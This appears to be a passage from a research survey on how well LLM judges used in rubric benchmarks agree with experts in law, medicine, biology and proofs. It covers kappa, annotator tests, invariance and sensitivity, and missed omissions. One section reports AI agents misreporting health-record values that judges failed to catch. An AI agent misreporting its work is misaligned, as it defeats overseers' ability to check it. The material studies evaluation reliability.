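Haiku's errors in Zhu's study were almost all in one direction. It accepted 10.4% of the unmet criteria and rejected 0.1% of the met ones, which added nearly half a criterion to the average answer's total. This bias was visible when Haiku's verdicts were compared with the correct ones, but not from KR-20. The comparison also showed that 5 of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. A developer who has correct verdicts can rewrite the faulty criteria and use the two error rates to correct the scores.

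## How closely judges agree with domain experts

Researchers compare LLM judges with expert labels because real medical and legal answers, unlike Zhu's prepared ones, don't come with correct verdicts. Experts make mistakes and disagree with each other, so even a perfect judge wouldn't always match them.

In the standard check, several experts and the judge apply the same criteria to the same answers. Researchers then compare how closely the judge agrees with the experts with how closely the experts agree with each other. A kappa of 0.60 between the judge and the experts is poor if the experts reach 0.85 among themselves, but good if they reach only 0.59.

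### Finance and law

For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three candidate judges grade answers to 101 tasks.

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were on par with an expert and chose o4-mini because it cost less. Both judges scored slightly above the expert baseline on kappa and slightly below it on macro-F1.

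The experts' two figures are hard to reconcile. For any single table of yes-or-no verdicts,

$$\text{macro-F1} \le \frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

and the two sides are equal when both graders mark "met" equally often. The judges' figures all satisfy this, but a kappa of 0.589 allows a macro-F1 of at most 0.795, not 0.813. The researchers may have averaged the two statistics over different groups of verdicts, or one figure may be wrong. If 0.813 is correct, the experts' kappa was at least 0.63, and both judges fell slightly short of it.

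In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts graded answers to 50 tasks. The benchmark's judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.4% of verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.589. That is close to the ceiling only if the three experts agreed with each other about as well. PRBench's baseline can't be used to settle this because it comes from different questions and criteria. The experts' work cost about $221 in total, so most developers could afford a check of this size.

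### Medicine

Agreement on HealthBench is lower. In a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* reports a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.681 among the physicians. This October 2026 result reproduces OpenAI's original finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than physicians agree with each other. By the inequality above, the corresponding kappas could be as low as 0.41 and 0.36.

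The physicians' grades cover HealthBench's consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. These grades give little direct evidence about criteria written for a single conversation, which make up most of the benchmark.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* reports much higher agreement. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 questions based on real laboratory reports, giving 1,296 verdicts. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the physicians' majority vote (95% interval 0.915 to 0.945). As a baseline, the researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. The physicians' average macro-F1 was 0.904. Kappa was 0.861 for the judge and 0.810 for the physicians.

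The benchmark also divides its criteria into six stages of clinical work.

| Stage | Judge (macro-F1) | Physicians (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating an index or clinical score | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying the relevant information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Matching the case to published evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.873 | 0.809 |
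| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |

Both the judge and the physicians did worst on applying evidence to the patient, the stage closest to domain reasoning. Individual physicians' kappas at this stage ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The judge did worse than the physicians only on critical errors.

The researchers had decided to accept the judge if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average. The judge clearly met the first condition. The second is a weak test because the interval gets wider as the number of labels falls, so a poor judge could pass because the sample was small.

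Zheng and colleagues ran a much larger check for their Chinese benchmark. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, graded answers by the same 11 models to 250 cases on 30 criteria per case, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Agreement between the groups averaged a macro-F1 of 0.772, but it varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2.

GPT-5.1, the main judge, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.779 for the first group and 0.738 for the second. But it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. These figures imply that GPT-5.1 failed about 35% of the criteria that the first group passed and passed about 8% of those the group failed. A model's score would be 14 to 17 points lower with GPT-5.1 as the judge than with physicians, a difference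 that macro-F1 does not show.

Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 partly because it was strict. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Its agreement rose from 0.782 to 0.844 with the first group and from 0.771 to 0.808 with the second. The test answers came from models absent from the training data, but they apparently covered the same 250 cases, so the trained judge may have learned how physicians interpret the criteria for those particular cases.

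### Biology and a lower baseline

Some studies compare the judge with people without special training. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, measures the average gap between a grader's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. On BioTAQ, a set of 48 biology questions graded by three doctoral-level biologists, the gap was 0.120 for GPT-4.1 and 0.187 for three research assistants with at most introductory college biology. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was 0.015 and not statistically significant. On school essays, the adjusted advantage over nonexperts was 0.030 and statistically significant.

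A judge that does better than nonexperts may still do much worse than an expert. Dev and colleagues did not measure how much one biologist's scores differed from the others', so their study can't show whether the judge does.

The study also compared five ways of grading. Giving GPT-4.1 the experts' rubric in a single prompt usually worked as well as the more elaborate methods. Grading one item at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on BioTAQ from 0.263 to 0.155 but slightly increased GPT-4.1's, from 0.120 to 0.144. HealthBench's practice of sending each criterion separately may therefore matter more for weak judges than for strong ones.

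### An early warning from dietetics and mental health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found that an LLM judge agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. They wrote 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each question in their field. GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

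Experts and the GPT-4 judge also gave different reasons for their choices. Experts rejected answers that contained harmful or outdated advice, such as one that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked these problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client.

Ten lay people in each field agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned such models mainly on lay users' preferences. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points in each field, or only one question out of 25. The gap between GPT-4 and the expert baseline is also small, at about three questions in each field.

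The newer results in finance, law and medicine don't show such a gap, but those studies changed the grading task as well as the judge. In Szymanski's study, the experts and GPT-4 each had to decide what makes an answer good. Graders in the newer studies only had to decide whether an answer met a stated criterion, so some of the improvement probably comes from the rubrics.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) offers better evidence that LLM judges no longer agree more with lay people than with experts. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed more with experts than with crowd workers on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. This may be partly because the crowd workers rated carelessly, since their most common score was 4 on every criterion. Neither the judges' nor the crowd workers' fluency scores tracked the experts' scores. Judging a summary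 also takes less specialist knowledge than judging a diet for someone with diabetes.

*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* compared LLM judges with human experts on sentences for oil-drilling reports. Larger judges were more consistent, but reliability still varied greatly with the prompt and the way scores were combined. Smaller judges failed to check numbers and terminology properly, even with a structured rubric.

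### From agreement to validity

A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still produce scores that are a poor measure of reasoning. One reason is that a careless expert lowers the agreement rate the judge has to match. Suppose one expert is right on 95% of verdicts, another is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. They agree 72.5% of the time. A judge that is right on 82% of verdicts agrees with them 72.4% of the time on average, so it appears to match an expert even though it makes more than three times as many mistakes as the careful one.

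That calculation assumes independent errors. If the judge and the experts all accept a confident but unsupported conclusion, agreement rises even though validity falls. A judge may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the answer, as the laboratory-report study acknowledges.

Judges can also come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two graders. Their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On HealthBench, the rewriting did not meet the study's preset criteria for either kind of agreement.

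Agreement between LLM judges and people also depends on the rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five LLM judges and three people score the same answers to questions about culture on three rubrics. For task quality, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation among people. For the other two rubrics, which were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% of the correlation among people.

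A pooled agreement figure can hide a judge's poor performance on reasoning criteria. Suppose a rubric benchmark has 90 routine criteria and 10 about reasoning. On the routine criteria, the judge agrees with experts 95% of the time, and experts agree with each other 90% of the time. On the reasoning criteria, the judge agrees with experts only 50% of the time, and experts agree with each other 80% of the time. Overall, the judge's agreement is 90.5% and the experts' is 89%, so the judge appears to agree with experts as well as they agree with each other, despite failing on the criteria that matter most for measuring reasoning. PRBench's kappa pools all criteria, so we don't know what it would be for "Application of Law to the Facts" alone.

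Expert labels on given criteria also don't show whether the criteria describe a good answer. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers for 285 of their cases and had other physicians grade them. These answers met only 34% of the criteria. In the comparison of 11 models on 250 cases, physicians marked 51% to 54% of the criteria as met. The cases were not the same, but the difference is large. Perhaps the models give more complete advice than a doctor would, or the rubrics include material that a competent doctor would leave out. Higher agreement about verdicts can't settle this, because every grader had to accept the criteria as given. It would be more informative to have experts rate whole answers without the rubric and compare their ratings with the rubric scores.

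The answers in these checks often come from very few models. PRBench used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the laboratory-report study used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and BioTAQ used only Mistral-7B. Zheng and colleagues' range of 0.706 to 0.837 suggests that the choice of model matters, since some models' answers are evidently much harder to grade than others'. Macro-F1 between physicians was below 0.6 in more than 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the hardest models to grade, compared with about 6% for the three easiest. A developer therefore needs expert labels on answers from both a model and its fine-tuned version before relying on a judge to compare them.

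### The alternative annotator test

Claims that an LLM judge is "on par with an expert" usually rest on two numbers that look similar. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the judge is on par. The test needs at least three human annotators and about 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

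1. Leave out one expert, $j$. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining experts who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with expert $j$.
2. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the proportion of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the expert's, and $\rho^h_j$ the proportion on which the expert's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both.
3. Choose a margin $\varepsilon$, which is how much worse than a person the judge may be in return for being cheaper and faster.
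4. Test whether $\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$ with a paired t-test. If the result is statistically significant, the judge "wins" against that expert.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several related tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose there are 100 items and three experts. With the first expert left out, the judge matches the other two better than that expert does on 7 items, the expert matches them better on 8, and the remaining 85 are ties. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f$ = 0.92 and $\rho^h$ = 0.93. With a margin of 0.1, the t-statistic is −2.31 and the p-value is about 0.01, so the judge wins if the result stays significant after correction for multiple tests. With half as many items and the same proportions, the p-value would be just above 0.05 and the judge would not win. With no margin, the judge would have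 to be significantly better than the expert, and it would fail even with 100 items.

The margin therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, and so does the prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that on nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed, but only "with some prompting technique". Trying several prompts and keeping the best one makes a model more likely to pass by chance.

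Rubric grading also violates the t-test's assumption that items are independent. Verdicts on 16 criteria for one answer are related, since a vague answer may be hard to grade on all of them. A tester can account for this by resampling whole questions with all their verdicts, as the laboratory-report study did for its confidence intervals.

Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of another annotator from the same pool, on the same kind of material. If the annotators were junior doctors, a pass shows that the judge reproduces junior doctors' labels as well as another junior doctor would. The test can't detect errors that all the annotators make.

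The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical when experts have little time. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one at random with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha stays within a set margin of the human panel's in more than 95% of the resamples. The default margin allows disagreement to grow by a tenth at the panel size used to set it. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56.

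Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which the original test couldn't handle. Models passed in 35% of the 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass in contract law would be weak evidence of a pass in tax law. The researchers recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there may be no shared standard for the judge to follow.

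PRBench's check, with two experts, was too small for either test.

### When experts legitimately differ

Some disagreements between experts can be correctly resolved. In Zheng and colleagues' study, physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left a warning sign, a drug restriction or a follow-up plan implicit. Those writing the criteria could specify whether an implicit mention counts. In other cases one expert has missed a sentence, and a majority vote or another opinion will usually correct the mistake.

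Two specialists may read the same answer carefully and still disagree because their profession is divided on the question. One might require a scan before treatment while the other would treat first, and both could cite good evidence. A majority vote then counts the less common opinion as an error, even though it is defensible.

Comparing judge-expert agreement with expert-expert agreement can make the judge look better than the experts. If 70% of qualified experts would mark a criterion as met, two experts chosen at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random expert 70% of the time, so it exceeds the expert baseline without any expertise that the experts lack. It also gives the answer full credit for the criterion, while the experts would give 0.7 on average.

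Averaging examiners' marks can also produce a score that reflects no examiner's judgment. In the Thai bar-exam example, the examiners gave marks of 1, 7 and 8, and the models' scores were close to the average of 5.3.

If experts differ along a known division, such as country or specialty, a tester can check the judge against each group separately. Omar and colleagues suggest this version of their test because a judge can pass on the whole pool while disagreeing with a smaller group in it. This version requires enough labels from every group. If both approaches are acceptable, the rubric's author can instead rewrite the criterion to accept either one, provided the answer gives a sound reason for it.

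Keeping each expert's labels, rather than only the majority verdict, also lets a developer score a model separately by each expert's labels. If a fine-tuned model scores higher than the original under every expert's verdicts, the conclusion that it improved on that rubric holds despite the experts' disagreement. If it scores higher under only some of them, whether it improved depends on whose professional standard the developer adopts, and a more accurate judge would not change that.

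## Whether the scores respond to reasoning

Anyone who reads a rubric score as a measure of domain reasoning makes four assumptions: that a model can't answer the questions without reasoning, that the rubric gives points for reasoning, that the judge detects missing or wrong steps, and that the written explanation matches how the model reached its answer. If any of these is false, a score can rise even though the model reasons no better.

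### Where the argument can fail

Some questions need less reasoning than they appear to, because a model may remember a proof or skip the hard part by citing a powerful theorem. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave five models 272 university-level proof problems and found that the models often cited advanced theorems where a course would expect a derivation from basic definitions.

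A rubric can also award most of its points for factual correctness. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Factual correctness averaged 72%, but accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. A rubric with mostly factual criteria would have given these answers a good score.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric based on the form that German law schools teach for case solutions, which state the legal rule, define its elements, apply each element to the facts, and only then conclude. The judge scores the application to the facts separately. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent writing can hide that this step is missing.

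A model's reasoning and its final answer may not match, even when the judge checks the reasoning. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's reasoning included signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was a blockage in the duodenum, just below it. Physicians marked the diagnosis wrong, while LLM judges gave it full marks even though their prompt included the correct diagnosis.

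A score for written reasoning also cannot show whether the model relied on that reasoning. This matters to a researcher studying how the model reaches its conclusions, but it may not matter to a doctor who wants an explanation to check.

### The case against LLM judges, and a narrower claim

Chehbouni and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers adopted LLM judges before checking their validity. They question four common beliefs: that LLM judges can stand in for people, evaluate capably, scale well, and cost little. Their objections to the first two bear most directly on reasoning.

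Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings only works if the judge and the humans rate the same quality. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three studies tested judges on fluency using SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. One study gave the judge a new definition of fluency, another gave no definition, and the third used the original definition but added the word "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Judges also tend to apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and to confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance.

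A judge's explanations usually have face validity, meaning they look plausible, but they may not give the real reason for a verdict. The studies that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed didn't test whether they did.

The critique draws on summarisation, data annotation and safety filtering, mostly with older models. Expert-written rubrics address part of it, because the judge and the experts work from the same specific criteria, but the rubrics don't address the point about explanations.

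The best reply is that a score can be valid for a narrower claim. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. A score may be weak evidence that a model reasons well about law, but good evidence that its written solutions to German exam questions contain the steps examiners look for. That claim is plausible for Nagl and colleagues' benchmark, since German examiners also grade the written solution and the judge's scores track theirs fairly well. It may be enough for a law school choosing a study aid. But even the narrower claim fails if the judge passes solutions that never apply the law to the facts, so the judge still needs testing on solutions with missing or faulty steps.

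### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test judges by editing the text they grade. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the meaning intact and changes it when an edit alters the meaning in a way that matters to the criterion. Let $J(x)$ be the verdict on a text $x$, and $J(Tx)$ the verdict after an edit $T$. The two measures are

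$$S = \Pr[J(Tx) = J(x)] \quad \text{for edits that preserve the meaning}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(Tx) \neq J(x)] \quad \text{for edits that change it}$$

$S$ is called invariance and $R$ sensitivity.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. One model edited the sentences, and a model from a different family checked the edits. Three people who didn't know which sentence was the original then decided whether either one claimed too much. This left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't. Seven judges graded the sentences on a scale, and Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts using a cut-off for each judge that kept that judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher.

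| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Sensitivity to wider claims | Sensitivity to stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
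| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Seven judges, tested across four domains, changed their verdicts on an average of about 5% of the harmless edits (invariance 0.945), but on only 32% of the edits that should have changed them (sensitivity 0.319).

Invariance and sensitivity don't limit each other, because they are measured on separate sets of edits. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges average 0.5 and both are useless, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately. For the same reason, evidence that formatting or word order doesn't affect a judge's verdict doesn't show whether a faulty argument would.

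The last two columns of the table separate two ways of overclaiming. In the sentence "The drug may lower blood pressure in older men," changing "older men" to "adults" widens the claim to more people, while deleting "may" strengthens the claim about the same people. All seven judges detected widened claims more often than strengthened ones, though the difference was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout, which missed nearly everything. The judges detected changes such as "some" to "all" most often (0.445) and deleted hedges least often (0.210). However, the detection rates for the two categories overlap. Deleting the conditions under which researchers observed an effect counts as strengthening a claim, but the judges detected it more often than two of the four kinds of widening.

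These numbers may not transfer to rubric grading in medicine or law, because the edits changed single sentences, the criterion was overclaiming, and most of the judges were small, cheap models. A judge could also lower its grade in response to an edit without crossing the cut-off, and the edit would still count as missed. The invariance figure is probably too high, because it covers only formatting, formality and clause order. Chen and colleagues dropped the edits that added length when their annotators couldn't agree whether these preserved the meaning.

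They also say in the abstract that asking a model to be accurate makes its claims narrower but stronger, though they say in the main text that they did not measure this. They also did not test their prediction that a majority vote among judges would raise invariance without raising sensitivity.

### What surface features can predict

A judge's low sensitivity to reasoning can go unnoticed if the labels used to validate it are predictable from surface features of the text. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on public sets of preference labels. The classifiers saw only an answer's length, its punctuation and formatting, or short strings of characters. Given two answers to the same prompt, they picked the one the label favoured 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes, and worst on RM-Bench, whose designers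 had varied the style of the answers.

In RewardBench, the preferred answer was the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would score almost 60% without considering the content of either answer.

Agreement with 67% of the MT-Bench votes doesn't show that a judge can do anything these classifiers can't. Agreement with 85% would be better evidence, because the judge would have to use information the classifiers missed, though that information might not be the reasoning. The short character strings carry some content, so the classifiers' figures slightly overstate what appearance alone can predict.

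### Flawed steps behind a correct conclusion

Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether judges notice faulty reasoning, because the question already states the conclusion, leaving only the steps to assess. For QEDBENCH, 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs and marked where the errors were. They gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs.

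| Judge | Share of failed proofs it passed | Share of sound proofs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 98% |

The last column is derived from each judge's overall pass rate. A judge that ignored the steps would pass sound and flawed proofs equally often. The gap between the two pass rates was 53 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Pro and 23 for Llama 4 Maverick, so both responded to the reasoning to some degree. Still, even the best judge accepted more than a third of the proofs that experts had failed. Some of these were probably near misses, since an expert score of 0.75 also counted as a fail.

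The errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because they penalised proofs that left out steps an expert would take for granted. Llama 4 Maverick also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

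Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that better rubrics won't help much, because giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric only lowered its correlation with the experts' scores from 0.69 to 0.67. This is weak evidence because the experts had graded with the more permissive rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly might well have agreed with them less.

A judge can look well calibrated on average and still misjudge serious errors. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) overscored 10.8% of solutions by more than one point and underscored 12.2%, so the errors nearly cancelled out. But when the researchers read 50 solutions where the grader's scores were far from the experts', they found that it often treated a fatal gap as a missing justification and gave partial credit. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a grader's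 scores correlated highly with experts' scores over 840 solutions, but it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on correct but unusual proofs.

A judge may also reject a proof for the wrong reason. On one graph theory topic in *GTBench* (2026), the experts classed most errors as hallucinations, while the judge classed the same answers as using the wrong algorithm. The score may be right in such cases, but a developer who relied on the judge's comments would try to fix the wrong problem.

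In medicine, Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 answers about rare diseases that physicians had scored at 0.25 or less out of 1. The judges saw the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, yet GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of these answers and Llama 3.1 8B passed 88.7%. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained for medicine, passed all 138 answers for which it gave a valid score. These judges are small or old, and many of the answers had a wrong diagnosis as well as flawed reasoning. The study is therefore better evidence that fluent reasoning can lead a weak judge to pass a wrong diagnosis than that judges miss flawed reasoning when the diagnosis is right.

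Judges did much better on medical calculations. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a model that checked each step separately agreed with experts on 78.3% to 97.8% of labels, depending on the type of step. For all but one type, its agreement with experts was higher than the agreement between any two human annotators. One answer had the correct final value but some made-up intermediate steps, which the model detected.

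The difference is probably because a medical calculation follows a known formula, so the judge can check each step against it. A theorem can be proved in many ways, so the judge has to work out whether the given proof is valid. Legal arguments are probably closer to proofs in this respect. The automated grader of the Polish exam gave too much weight to style and length and rated some fatally flawed answers as nearly passing.

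### Missing steps

LLM judges detect omissions less reliably than false statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

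Rewording the prompt or taking a majority vote didn't solve the problem of missed omissions. Listing the facts from the consultation and then checking the note for each one helped, but the most sensitive version of this method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the complete ones.

A rubric with one criterion per step already works like a checklist, so rubric judges may be better than Fox and colleagues' judges at noticing a missing step. But even the checklist methods failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

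Sometimes the judge can't see the missing step at all. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs by AI agents working in electronic health records and introduced one clinical error into each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight judges then assessed 416 faulty runs and the correct ones. Ghafouri measured how much more often a judge flagged a faulty run than its correct counterpart:

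$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct run})$$

A $\Delta$ of 0 means that the judge can't tell the two apart, and 1 means that it always can.

| What the judge saw | $\Delta$, final answer unchanged | $\Delta$, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
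| Also the data from the health record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

No judge, however capable, can detect an error that leaves the judge's input unchanged. The benchmark's own grader, a program that checks the agent's orders, accepted all 38 runs in which a laboratory check was skipped.

Showing the judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve detection overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. Perhaps they trusted a confident explanation and didn't check the data. A judge of reasoning therefore needs the facts of the case more than it needs a longer explanation. HealthBench's judge has those facts because it sees the whole conversation.

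### One answer, four edits

The tenancy question shows how a tester could apply this to a rubric. Suppose a model answers:

"You owe rent for April. Your lease requires 60 days' notice and accepts notice by email. You emailed on 1 March, so the notice period ends on 30 April. It's a good idea to keep a copy of the email."

This answer meets all four positive criteria and scores 21/21 = 1.00. The table shows how each edit should affect the score, and what the rubric gives if the judge makes no mistakes.

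| Edit | New text | A valid score should | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "April's rent is still due", with the other sentences reworded in the same way | stay at 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deletion of the decisive step | The sentence about 1 March and 30 April is gone | fall | 0.71 |
| Right conclusion, wrong reason | "The 60 days run from the end of March, so the notice period ends on 30 May" | fall at least as far as after the deletion | 0.71 |
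| Irrelevant legal terms, added after the deletion | "Force majeure and quiet enjoyment may also be relevant" | stay at 0.71 | 0.71 |

The paraphrase tests invariance. If the score drops, the judge may be looking for particular words.

With the calculation deleted, the answer meets the same criteria as answer A in the original example, which also lacked it, so its score should fall. A lenient judge might do the arithmetic itself and credit the answer with the missing step, leaving the score at 1.00.

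The wrong reason also leads to the correct conclusion about April, but it would make the tenant pay for most of May. A score for reasoning should arguably be lower here than after the deletion, since a false step is worse than an unstated one. This rubric can't make that distinction even with a perfect judge, because both answers fail the calculation criterion. Its author could add a criterion worth −4 points for giving a wrong end date, which would lower the score to 11/21 = 0.52. A careless judge might instead raise the score by passing the calculation criterion just because the answer contains a date calculation.

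The irrelevant terms must be added to an imperfect answer, because a score of 1.00 can't rise. If they raise the score above 0.71, the judge is rewarding legal vocabulary. An expert should confirm that the terms are irrelevant, because Chen and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about added text.

A clinical version would need a physician to choose the decisive step. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) provides a useful starting point by listing what a sound diagnosis must do: check the key evidence, rule out alternatives, resolve contradictions, consider useful tests, and justify stopping the search. For example, deleting the test result that ruled out a competing diagnosis would leave the conclusion correct but unsupported.

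One answer isn't enough to test a judge. With a few hundred edited answers, a tester could calculate invariance and sensitivity for each type of edit and see whether low sensitivity comes from the rubric or the judge.

### When the judge answers a different question

Judges can fail to measure reasoning because the researcher asked them about something else. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a system had denied a request. When a system denies a request for several reasons, an explanation that gives only one may be true, but fixing that problem won't get the request approved.

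Three judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. An explanation was useful if changing the facts it named would get the request approved, but the ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. The chance that a judge rated a useful explanation above a useless one was 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. When the prompt asked directly whether changing the named facts would lead to approval, the figure rose for all three judges, to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.67 for Qwen 3.8 27B, which was still too weak to answer the question well.

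*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how a similar mismatch produced a false finding. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. Rodrigues tested whether the other agents would adopt the error if they could read the booking agent's messages. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, flagged any statement that conflicted with the true facts. The hallucination rate it measured rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents shared messages, and Rodrigues concluded that the error was spreading.

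But the judge also flagged agents that had caught the mistake. It counted a planner that wrote "the booking agent says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" as hallucinating because the planner had mentioned the wrong city. Rodrigues had three other judges relabel the outputs, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else.

| What counts as an error | Effect of sharing messages | 95% interval |
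|---|---|---|
| Any conflicting statement, original judge | +0.265 | 0.225 to 0.305 |
| Any mention of a wrong value, new judges | +0.200 | 0.152 to 0.247 |
| Only wrong values the agent asserts, new judges | −0.021 | −0.046 to +0.004 |

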